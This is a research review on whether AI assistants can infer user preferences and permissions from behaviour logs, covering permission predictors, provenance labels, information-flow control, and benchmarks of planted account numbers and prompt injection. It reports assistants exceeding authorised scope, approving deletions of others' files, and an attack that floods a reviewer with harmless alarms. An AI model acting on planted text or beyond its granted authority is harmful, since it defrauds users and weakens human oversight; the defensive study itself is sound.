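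All three systems learn from behaviour, but an assistant that acts for someone needs to know what that person would endorse on reflection, which often differs from what they do. The LongNAP paper illustrates its prediction task with a user who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. Another snooze is a good prediction. But the user presumably set the alarm because they wanted to get up, so an assistant that learned from this habit to silence the alarm would be working against their plan.

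People also do things badly because they don't know a better way. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who used Find and Replace in Excel to turn "W" into "Woman" in a column, produced entries that read "Womenomen", and used Find and Replace again to repair them. A formula would have done the job in one step. The researchers' system identified 14 common kinds of action from screen recordings with over 90% accuracy, but it would still have been wrong to conclude from such a record that this participant preferred Find and Replace. In a study, 20 participants liked the system's suggestions for working differently better than those of an assistant they had to prompt.

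In a log, actions taken under pressure or for lack of choice can look the same as actions taken by preference. Someone who always books the 6 a.m. flight may hate early mornings but have an employer who pays only for the cheapest fare. *BehaviorMem* (2026), which builds user models from real shopping records, acknowledges that the records don't directly explain the needs behind a purchase. It tries to infer those needs anyway, and it may often succeed for products. But the employer's fare rule may never have appeared on the user's screen, in which case a log of on-screen activity would not contain it.

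A logged choice may also have been made for somebody else, or by somebody else. If a couple share a laptop and an account, the log will mix their choices without showing who made which. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests a simpler case. A user who has said they like jasmine tea buys some more, either for themselves or as a birthday present for a sister, and later asks what to buy for themselves. The expected answer is jasmine tea in the first case and something new in the second. All ten stored memories of the gift correctly identified who it was for. But the second answer is debatable, because buying tea for a sister doesn't cancel the user's earlier remark. An assistant with only a purchase record would have even less information about what the user wants.

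User models are also slow to reflect changes in preferences. In *HabitusMem*, two assistants were asked ten questions about a preference that the user had withdrawn. The first answered only one correctly and the second only two, even though the memory recorded the withdrawal. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that old memories still affected answers after the assistant had recognised newer ones. It also describes an assistant that recommended quick decisions as a procedure for a whole group because one user liked them.

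Learning from feedback, as Coco does, can correct some of these mistakes, but the assistant can also shape the preferences it is learning. Coco suggested quiz questions to one participant who was studying new material. She liked the idea and kept using it, and Coco became better at offering it. This was a good result, but her preference came from Coco's suggestion. Shao and colleagues warn that the same process could reinforce undesirable habits, and they recommend letting users inspect and correct what the system has learned. They disabled such editing during the study to measure the automatic learning alone.

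### Preferences that don't exist yet

Sometimes a log contains no preference because the user hasn't formed one. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation first. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation.

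The sample was small and mostly young, and the purchase was imaginary, but the finding is hard to dispute. Someone who has never heard of a raglan sleeve has no opinion about it, so an assistant can't find one even in a complete log.

Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated customers, each based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. The assistant had to find one item that the real person had later bought or liked, and the simulated customer had to pick it from a list of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when all the preferences were stated at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when the customer began with a few preferences and had to form the rest in conversation.

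The researchers gave two models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 mini, access to the customer's history and found no significant benefit, even though they had used that same history to decide which features each customer would find easy or hard to judge. Success rates fell for both models in all three product categories. Most of the drops were small enough to be noise, but GPT-4.1 mini's rate for films fell from 46% to 24%. Customers also ended the conversations with fewer preferences formed. This may be because the assistants relied on the history and did less to help the customer think, though the study doesn't establish this.

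GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46% when complete catalogue descriptions of the example items replaced the assistant's own. From these, the customer learned about features they hadn't considered.

These results are consistent with the large gains that Liu and colleagues found with a phone history, because there the missing detail was a fact already in the record. A log can supply such facts, but it helps much less when the user has never faced the choice before. Both models in the shopping test are now old, and a purchase history is far narrower than a full action log, so a newer assistant with more data might get some benefit, though it would still have to infer a preference that the customer didn't yet have.

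### From a belief to an action

None of these studies measures whether an assistant's actions became safer. They count true statements, matching predictions, offers that users welcomed and correct purchases. A safety test would compare how many actions users would have refused with and without the log, and would give more weight to the harmful ones. Predicting people's permission decisions is closer to such a test, but it is a separate task with its own evidence.

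A memory system may not store a user's preference, and a preference it does store may not affect what the assistant does. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), two systems learned from a user's browsing history how to navigate a blog but didn't store which category of article the user liked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) looked at preferences about how an assistant should deal with its user, including when to make contact uninvited. Three memory systems scored about 50%, the same as no memory. In one case, the user had objected to being contacted. All four memory stores examined held the objection, but only one passed it to the assistant.

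The closest thing to a safety test is a set of case studies in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026). In one, the memory recorded the assistant's own suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four assistants followed this supposed preference without checking.

A complete record didn't solve the problem either. In another case, four assistants had the whole conversation history, and all of them sent a report without asking for confirmation, even though this is the kind of action for which people propose consulting a log. Three still sent it when tested again without the user's earlier reply. In a third case, assistants took an instruction that the user had accepted for calls with one person and applied it to a call with someone else. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

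## Using past behaviour to decide what an assistant may do

To decide whether an assistant may do something, a system only has to predict whether the user would allow it, which doesn't require a full picture of the user. Wu and colleagues built a predictor for requests to share personal data, and it matched people's answers 85.1% of the time. At that accuracy, an assistant that relied on the predictor for everything could still share something against its user's wishes about once a day.

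### What people said they would share

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and removed two for invalid answers. Participants imagined they were training a future personal assistant. The researchers first asked about their attitudes to privacy, to make them think carefully, and warned them that the assistant or its tools might ask for unnecessary data.

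Each participant then answered 20 permission questions about invented scenarios, such as asking the assistant to retrieve last year's tax details. For each piece of data that the assistant wanted to give to a tool, the participant chose one of four answers:

- yes, always share
- yes, but ask me next time
- no, but ask me next time
- no, never share

In five of the 20 questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't require.

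Participants chose "always share" most often for entertainment data (55.6% of the time) and least often for financial data (22.2%). They were also more consistent about low-stakes subjects. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

Across all subjects, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%. The remaining answers, about 55%, applied only once. Wu and colleagues excluded these one-off answers from the predictor's data, along with people who gave lasting answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions (5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals) from 181 people.

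Excluding one-off answers makes sense, because they don't establish a lasting preference that a prediction could match. But it also removed the requests that people were least willing to settle in advance. A predictor that had to decide those too would probably score below 85.1%.

### How the predictor works

The predictor combines two methods. In the first, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) receives a short description of the user, covering age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. It also receives a list of the user's past decisions, each with the original request, the data, the tool that requested the data and the user's answer. The model then predicts the user's answer to a new request and rates its confidence. Because it works from examples in its instructions, it can handle a new type of data without retraining.

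The second method is collaborative filtering, which many shopping and film websites use for recommendations. It predicts a person's answer using the answers of people who have made similar choices. The program represents each person and each request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each list with the lists linked to it by past answers, so people who answered alike end up with similar lists. To make a prediction, it multiplies the person's numbers by the request's numbers, pair by pair, and adds up the results. If the total is above a set threshold, the program predicts "allow".

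Wu and colleagues combined the two methods by adding collaborative filtering's most confident recommendations, which covered 35.0% of requests, to the language model's instructions as extra examples. They then hid a fifth of the questions at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. The language model alone scored 84.4%, collaborative filtering alone scored 83.3%, and the combination scored 85.1%. Using other users' data therefore added little, and it was risky because the language model tended to follow a recommendation even when it was wrong.

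### How often it was wrong

The predictor wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused (false grants) and wrongly refused 14.8% of the requests they would have allowed.

In 100 requests with the same mix as the test, the user would refuse about 31 and allow about 69. The predictor would wrongly grant nearly five of the 31 and wrongly refuse about ten of the 69. At 20 requests a day, it would wrongly grant about one and wrongly refuse about two.

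Real users may refuse much less often. If they refused 3% of requests, as Claude Code's users do, and the predictor's error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly grant permission about once every 11 days, but wrongly refuse it nearly three times a day.

A system that granted every request in the test would have scored 69.3%, because most of the answers were permissions. The predictor's accuracy of 85.1% is therefore a smaller improvement than it first appears, though it did roughly halve the number of errors.

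A system can reduce errors by deciding only the clearest cases and asking the user about the others. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but coverage (the share of requests the system decides by itself) fell to 25.9%. At 20 requests a day, the predictor would decide about five a day and make about two mistakes a week, some of them harmless refusals. The user would still answer about 15 questions a day, so prompt fatigue would remain a problem.

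The predictor improved as it received more of a person's permission history:

| Past queries available | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly granted | Permissions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than a system that granted everything, though it made far fewer false grants. Adding the first few queries of history mostly reduced wrong refusals. False grants fell more slowly but were still falling with the longest histories, so more history would probably have reduced them further.

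A full action log may not predict permissions any better than these histories. The histories contained direct answers to permission questions, whereas a log consists mostly of clicks and typing. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether such a log improves the predictions.

The averages also hide large differences between people. The predictor made no false grants for 37.2% of users. For the fifth of users it predicted least accurately, its average accuracy was 69.7%, about what granting everything would achieve. One person shared freely in areas such as travel and health but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about that person only 49.0% of the time, because it applied patterns from one area to another where they didn't hold.

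It was also less accurate with sensitive data. It was always right about fitness goals but only 59.1% accurate on payment details. Most of the payment errors were overcautious, since it refused 87.5% of the payment-detail requests that people would have allowed. This is safer than allowing requests people would have refused, but it would frustrate users who wanted help with payments.

The participants had no real data at stake, and people may be more careful or more careless when they want a real task finished. The study covered only data sharing, so its error rates may not apply to sending money or deleting files. o3-mini is now an old model, and a current one might well predict better.

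### Learning from people's mistakes

Even a model that perfectly predicted a user's decisions would reproduce the user's mistakes. Wu and colleagues also asked participants which data they thought a task needed. When the assistant presented unneeded data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time if they had believed it was needed, and still shared it 37.5% of the time if they had correctly judged it unnecessary. Only 3.0% of participants never shared more than a task required.

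Suppose a travel tool asks for a passport number to book a domestic flight. The user assumes the airline needs it and chooses "always share". A predictor trained on that answer will give the number to the next travel tool that asks. The researchers score predictions by whether they agree with the user's choices, so they would count this one as correct even though the user was wrong.

The study may not have tested such cases. Wu and colleagues write that most of their analyses leave out the deliberately unneeded data, but it isn't clear whether this applies to the predictor. If it does, the 85.1% doesn't show how the predictor would respond to a tool that asks for too much.

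Prompt fatigue could make the approvals in a real history even less reliable. A predictor trained on the answers of Anthropic's testers would learn that most of them allow dangerous commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users may disagree with an assistant less over time because they are giving in more, not because the assistant has improved. It suggests planting known errors to check whether the user still catches them. Without such a test, a permission history can't show whether a user approved a command out of trust or inattention.

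Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar problem in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, because users can welcome an action that goes beyond a task. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example. But a predictor trained on the approvals would learn to exceed its instructions more often.

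People also become stricter after an assistant makes mistakes. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 32% of participants did not choose "never share" for any of the data that the task needed. When the assistant also asked for unneeded data, that figure fell to 21.2%. Users may therefore allow less after an assistant's first serious mistake than their earlier approvals suggest.

### Why a habit isn't permission

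An assistant can correctly predict what a user would do without having the user's consent to do it. When people do something themselves, they can check the circumstances each time. A business owner might pay the same freelancer every month, but only after comparing the invoice with the work received. After two years, the log would contain 24 payments but no record of these comparisons, which the owner made mentally. An assistant that paid the 25th invoice because the owner had paid the previous 24 would skip the check that justified each payment.

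A simple record of "allow" can also lose the limits of what the user permitted. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an assistant search a sales folder for prices and chooses "always allow". The assistant later uses the same tool to search the user's whole home folder, finds sensitive files and emails them with another tool. The user had approved both tools but had never agreed to send those files to anyone.

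Many people don't want to give lasting permission. More than half of the answers Wu and colleagues collected included "ask me next time". In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

Participants' earlier answers were also poor guides to their later ones. Before the simulated day, they judged examples of what the assistant might do. In 56 cases, they said "never" to an action beyond the assigned tasks and later had to decide on that same action. They approved it in 24. They may have changed their minds once they had the details, or they may have given in to the prompt. The sessions took about 11 minutes on average, so these answers went out of date quickly.

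In the mathematical framework of *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), new evidence can change an assistant's belief about what its user wants, but it doesn't change what the assistant is permitted to do. If the assistant doesn't know whether it has permission for an outside action, it may ask but may not act.

An assistant could reasonably use past purchases to choose a brand after the user has asked it to do the shopping, but those purchases don't authorise it to start shopping. A critic could reply that people often let others act on habit. For example, an office manager who reorders the usual printer paper doesn't need fresh consent for every box. But the employer has already put the manager in charge of supplies and can take that responsibility away, so habit only helps the manager do the job.

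A stronger reply is that explicit prompts often produce poor consent too. If people approve almost everything without reading it, using a good predictor that rarely interrupts them might fit their wishes better than constantly asking them. This seems right for small, easily undone actions, provided that the user has chosen to delegate them and can change that choice later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or withdraw permissions, though most of the five commercial assistants it examined allowed this.

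Acting on predictions can also create false evidence of consent. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied browsing assistants that may answer cookie notices by themselves. The website receives a signal of consent even though the user had no real chance to notice the question or decide. If a log records that answer as the user's choice, the assistant could use it to justify giving the same answer on the next site.

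### Tests on working assistants

Few researchers have tested learned permissions on assistants that carry out real tasks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) still listed learning from approval histories as a direction for research. It suggested that what the system learns could fade over time, unlike a permanent "always allow" setting.

The closest example is Hedwig, a programming assistant designed to learn when it should consult a developer (Shukla, Feng and Wang, *Hedwig*, 2026). Before each action, Hedwig checks any strict rules the developer has set. It then calculates a score from 13 features, such as the size of a change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. If the score is above 0.90, Hedwig proceeds silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it proceeds but marks the action for later review,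 and below 0.20 it asks the developer. Each new decision by the developer adjusts the weight of the features.

The researchers tested Hedwig on two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it 20 made-up decisions for each and then had it make 11 changes to a small program. A separate language model classified four of the changes as ones the cautious developer would want to approve. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only two. For the permissive developer, the separate model rated no questions as necessary, but Hedwig asked four.

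This is some evidence that an assistant can learn to be careful with a careful user. But it comes from one run per condition with no real users, so it isn't enough to estimate a false-grant rate. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative.

Hedwig also treats approval of at least 90% of past requests as a sign that a developer wants fewer interruptions. Many Claude Code users would meet that threshold, including people who had stopped reading the prompts. Hedwig limits the danger by keeping some checks whatever the approval rate, such as those on security-sensitive files.

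According to the paper's explanation of the published weights, learning made risky types of change count more towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and less for the permissive one. One would expect the opposite, so the mistake may be in the explanation and not in the program.

Another project, Janus, compares six designs for permission assistants. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists it for a conference in May 2027. One of the Janus assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one.

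Li and colleagues avoid much of this guesswork with ConLeash, which lets the user choose how far each permission extends. When an assistant asks to search a folder, for instance, the user can limit the permission to one file or extend it to the whole folder. ConLeash then allows requests within that boundary and asks the user again about any others. The user can also set absolute rules, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to other people.

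In 50 real assistant sessions with 1,435 tool calls, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 requests that crossed a boundary. Its 4.5% miss rate is not directly comparable with the predictor's 15.2%, which is the share of refused requests it wrongly granted. ConLeash checks a request against what the user has already agreed to, which is easier than guessing what the user would agree to, but it has to ask the user about anything new. Of the 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to the alternatives.

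A log might also help an automatic checker by giving it more context, but one study gives a reason for doubt. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the proposed actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one task, a user asked an assistant to delete the old files for a range of work tickets but meant only their own files. The assistant proposed deleting a colleague's file, and the checker approved it.

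For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the user's request nor anything the assistant had read contained the missing restriction. Yang and colleagues then varied what the checkers received, using the same procedure with several models. Given the request and the assistant's earlier tool calls, the checkers missed 58% of unauthorised actions. They missed 59% when also given the results of those calls and current facts about the files, such as who owned them. A single statement of what the user permitted cut the rate to 9%, and the statement and the extra facts together cut it to 1%.

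So the facts helped only once the checker had a rule to apply them to. The researchers took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, and ordinary users would write less exact ones. They also didn't test a log of past behaviour, which might sometimes reveal the rule. If a user had only ever deleted their own files, an assistant could guess that they were deliberately leaving other people's alone, but they may never have needed to delete any.

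In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, the assistants asked fewer questions when they received more of the user's history, and a larger share of their questions were useful. Asking less is an improvement when the history contains the answer, but it would be dangerous if an assistant treated a familiar pattern as an answer and stopped asking for permission.

### Using the log to spot unusual actions

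An assistant could also compare each action with the log, carrying out ordinary ones and stopping to check unusual ones. Security engineers call this anomaly detection. In the earlier example of a supplier whose bank details seem to have changed, the log might contain two years of payments to one account. A request to pay a different account would be unusual, so the assistant could ask the user to phone the supplier.

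The difficulty is that harmful actions are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

In 10,000 actions, the detector would catch 0.9 harmful actions on average and wrongly stop about 100 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 112 would be real.

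Checking 112 alarms could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from emptying a bank account. At ten seconds each, the checks would take only about 19 minutes. An assistant that takes 20 actions a day would raise an alarm about every five days, but one that takes 1,000 would raise about ten a day.

The larger worry is that users who have dismissed 111 false alarms may not read the 112th carefully. If they refused only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a detector that caught 90% of dangerous actions would prevent about 12% of them. People may pay more attention to a rare alarm than to a routine prompt, so the real figure could be much higher.

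*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how fatigue could make extra checking counterproductive. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes steadily less reliable. When that number was 25, sending the reviewer every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best setting sent 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones.

This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, and Turan used 125 programming actions chosen to be difficult, so the percentages don't predict what would happen with real people. But the simulation does illustrate a possible attack, in which someone could make an assistant propose many harmless actions that trigger alarms and then the harmful one. When the system referred most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time.

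In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless actions, for half of the alarms to be real. It would be easier to concentrate on situations where harm is more common. If one in 20 changes to a supplier's bank details were fraudulent, stopping every payment to a changed account would produce one real alarm in 20. That check doesn't require a record of every click, only a list of past payees and account numbers.

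Unusual behaviour is also a poor sign of harm in many cases. People move house, change jobs and travel, and a detector would interrupt them most often at those times. A careful fraudster can keep the usual amount and payment date and change only the account number. An attacker may even be able to forge the history the detector uses.

The baseline could also drift as assistants take over more tasks. If the log doesn't separate the assistant's actions from the user's, gradual changes in the assistant's behaviour become part of the baseline. After a year of automatic purchases, for example, the log might reflect the assistant's habits more than the user's.

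### The actions with the least history

People take small actions more often than expensive, irreversible ones. Someone may buy groceries every week but a house only once or twice in a lifetime. A log of past behaviour therefore has the most examples of the actions where a mistake matters least.

If a user has approved *n* similar requests and refused none, the true chance of a refusal could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 26% after ten approvals and 1% after 300.

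If a wrong payment would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary question, acting without asking makes sense only when the chance that the user would refuse is below 0.1%. Showing this from the user's record alone would take about 3,000 approvals without a refusal. A record might contain that many song choices, but it won't contain that many house deposits. The calculation also assumes that the next request resembles the earlier ones, which is least certain for a large and unusual decision.

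Collaborative filtering can fill some of the gap with other people's decisions. But Wu and colleagues found that people disagreed most about sensitive items such as account credentials, driving licence numbers and bank details, and agreed much more about their music and hobbies. Other people's decisions are therefore least helpful for the data that could do the most damage if misused.

Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If a predictor handled thousands of calendar entries correctly but wrongly allowed one transfer that emptied an account, its score would barely change. Developers would need to report wrongly granted permissions separately for high-stakes actions and weight each one by the harm it could do.

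They could also base the decision to ask on whether the user can undo the action, which an assistant can often judge without knowing the user's past. Hedwig doesn't yet do this, which Shukla and colleagues list among its limitations. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That would be a poor safeguard for a house deposit, because a user away from the screen would miss the countdown.

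## Recording who caused each action, and how the record can be falsified

Knowing what a user usually wants isn't enough to tell whether the user caused the current action. A payment may originate from the user, the assistant's own plan, another program or text that a stranger put in an email. The user may also have asked for the payment while the account number came from the stranger. A system that records the source of each part can trust the request without trusting the account number.

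### What an entry needs

A useful entry has at least five fields:

- actor: who or what carried out the step, such as the user, the assistant or another program
- source: where each value came from, such as the user's message or a particular email
- time: when the step happened
- authority: the request or standing rule that permitted it
- inputs: the earlier entries and data it drew on

A log has to record the actor and the source of the information in separate fields. If a user copies an account number from an email into a bank's website, the user is the actor and the email is the source. A log of clicks and typing might show only that the user entered the number, which would make the number look more trustworthy than it is.

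Existing systems keep some of these fields. For each memory, *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores the program that created it, the interface it came through, a trust score for that program and a history of every change. This makes it possible to find everything a compromised program wrote. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and records a separate origin for each value in a proposed action. It handles authority separately, by turning the user's authenticated request into a permission with a limited purpose, a budget and an expiry date. No text from the model can create or widen that permission.

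Most designs record the source only as trusted or untrusted. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assigns these labels by channel. The user's own messages count as trusted, while web pages, tool results and notes from other assistants count as untrusted. A program may lower the label on its own data but never raise it. Nobody has to judge whether a statement is true before labelling it, but this means the label isn't evidence of truth. For example, a supplier's accurate email is labelled untrusted, and a number the user misremembers is labelled trusted.

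### How labels travel from data to action

Information-flow control, a method from computer security, uses such labels to decide which actions a program may take. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how software does this for an assistant by labeling each piece of data, passing the labels on to anything the assistant derives from it, and checking them before each tool call.

The cautious rule for combining labels marks the result as trusted if every input is trusted, and as untrusted otherwise. A summary of nine trusted files and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted.

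Secrecy labels work similarly, except that each one lists who may read the data. If Alex and Priya may read one email, and Alex and Marco may read another, only Alex may read a text based on both. In Microsoft's example, Priya's email contains unpublished sales figures, and Marco asks about them in his. An assistant that has read both emails can't send Marco a reply without Alex's approval.

The software that checks the labels is separate from the model, so an attacker who deceives the model still can't change a label. But the cautious rule causes a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Once an assistant has read a single untrusted email, everything it writes is untrusted too, and soon it can do almost nothing without asking for permission.

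Two designs from 2025 limit this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the first, CaMeL, which Girrens and Wang describe in *SPA* (2026). One model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any outside data. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.

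If a user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the program might find the latest invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An email can't add a step to this program, but it can supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore needs a rule that limits where the payment tool's account numbers may come from, and its protection depends on someone writing that rule correctly.

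*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which is more flexible. It puts untrusted text into a sealed container, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text. The planning model may open the container, but its later actions then count as untrusted. It can also ask a second model a narrow question about the contents. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model can tell the planning model whether there is a request. The planning model needs only that yes or no to choose its next step, which leaves an attacker little room to pass it an instruction.

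Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The number of successful attacks fell from 152 against an unprotected assistant to zero with the label checks on. But with no attacker present, FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, while the unprotected assistant completed 98.8%. Average completion across the four settings, weighted by the number of tasks in each, fell from about 82% to 52%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, similarly put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

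Part of that loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are designed to prevent. Most of the rest came from GPT-4o mishandling the containers. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less.

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to label checks, because in practice an unprotected assistant would also burden the user with questions before any consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that each system completed without asking the user anything. With o3-mini, an assistant that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%, because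 its model takes the rules into account when planning.

This seems to be the better comparison for an assistant that can move money. It assumes that users stop every attack they are asked about. Anthropic's testers certainly didn't, but the assumption favours the systems that ask most.

Prudentia also lets the user vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if a stranger added one of the jobs, the user has vouched for that one too.

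*Sightline* (2026) tries to make the labels more precise by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and dropping the labels of the others. In its test, a rule based on the remaining labels let through none of 34 attack calls. Microsoft has added experimental label checks to GitHub's command-line programming assistant, but only for some tools. Labelling also adds work for developers, who have to define how labels pass through each tool of a new service they connect to Microsoft's software.

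### The supplier example, step by step

Suppose the user in the earlier example of a supplier's new bank details runs a small firm and has paid this supplier every month for two years, always to an account ending in 4471. At 9:02 an email arrives from the supplier's usual address with this month's invoice for £1,240. It says that payments should now go to an account ending in 8820. At 9:30 the user tells the assistant, "Pay the usual supplier."

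On past behaviour, this payment looks normal. The user knows the supplier, the amount is typical, the date is right, and the user has approved all 24 earlier payments. A predictor that used only those facts would allow it with high confidence. The provenance of each part gives a different picture:

| Part of the payment | Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Pay now | User's message at 9:30 | Trusted |
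| Payee | The usual supplier | User's message and list of past payees | Trusted |
| Amount | £1,240 | Invoice in the 9:02 email | Untrusted |
| Account | Ending in 8820 | Text of the 9:02 email | Untrusted |

A sensible rule would allow payments only to accounts that the user has supplied or confirmed. The user has done neither for this account, so the system should stop and ask. It should show both account numbers and explain that the new one comes from an unverified email. The user can then phone the supplier on a number from an older record, since any phone number in the email has the same untrusted label as the account number and could reach a fraudster. The amount is untrusted too, but invoices normally come from outside, and a limit based on past invoices would probably be enough.

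If the supplier confirms the change, the system adds a new entry for the account ending in 8820. The entry lists the user's confirmation as its source and the email as an input, and next month's payment can go ahead without a question. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the system can find and remove everything it derived from the email.

Mail servers can often verify a sender's address, but this shows only that the message came from that mailbox. If a system treats a verified address as trusted, as Costa and colleagues suggest it could, a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox will pass the check.

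Comparing the account number with past ones, as described earlier, could also catch this fraud. Neither that check nor checking provenance needs a log of the user's clicks and typing, but provenance also works when there is no history, such as on the first invoice from a new supplier.

### A test with planted account numbers

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested almost this situation on six models. Each model worked through 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant, storing details such as suppliers' bank accounts and using them later. Some of the documents it read contained planted details or instructions, 150 per model. In one condition, the memories had no labels. In another, the model could see a label on each memory but ignore it. In the last, separate software enforced the labels and asked a simulated user before acting on anything untrusted.

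The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing four of the models the label was almost enough to stop them acting on untrusted memories. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini acted on them in none of the 566 cases where they had no other memories to act on, whereas Llama did in 347 of 349. Whether a developer can rely on labels alone therefore depends on the model.

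All of Llama's remaining failures under enforcement happened because the simulated user approved a bad payment. Motwani assumed that this user would approve one bad request in ten. When the user approved one in two, Llama's failure rate rose to 15.3%. Given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the real approval rate may be higher than one in ten.

Even when there was no attacker, enforcement lowered the share of requests that models completed correctly without involving the user, from 89% to 100% without labels to 86% for every model. Most of the difference came from genuine details that arrived by email, each of which required one exchange with the user. That extra step seems acceptable for payments.

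Showing labels without enforcing them reduced some models' performance more, by up to 30 percentage points. The software regularly merged memories on the same subject and gave the merged memory the least trusted label among them. A bank account the user had confirmed could therefore become untrusted again, and untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions. The assistant then had to ask the user to confirm the account again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted memories with untrusted ones.

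The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The test also seems to have left out the hardest legitimate case, in which a supplier really does change banks. Under Motwani's enforced rules, a value from the user outranks any other. This would stop the fraud in the earlier example, but it could also send the money to an account the supplier has closed. The system needs to detect the conflict and ask the user, even when it already has a trusted value.

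### How planted text gets into the record

Attackers can reach an assistant through its log, because software that captures the text on a screen also captures what strangers have written there. OpenAI warned users of Chronicle, its earlier screen-recording feature, that Codex might follow malicious instructions on sites they visited. Without Chronicle, Codex would have to read the page itself to be exposed to those instructions, rather than the user merely opening it.

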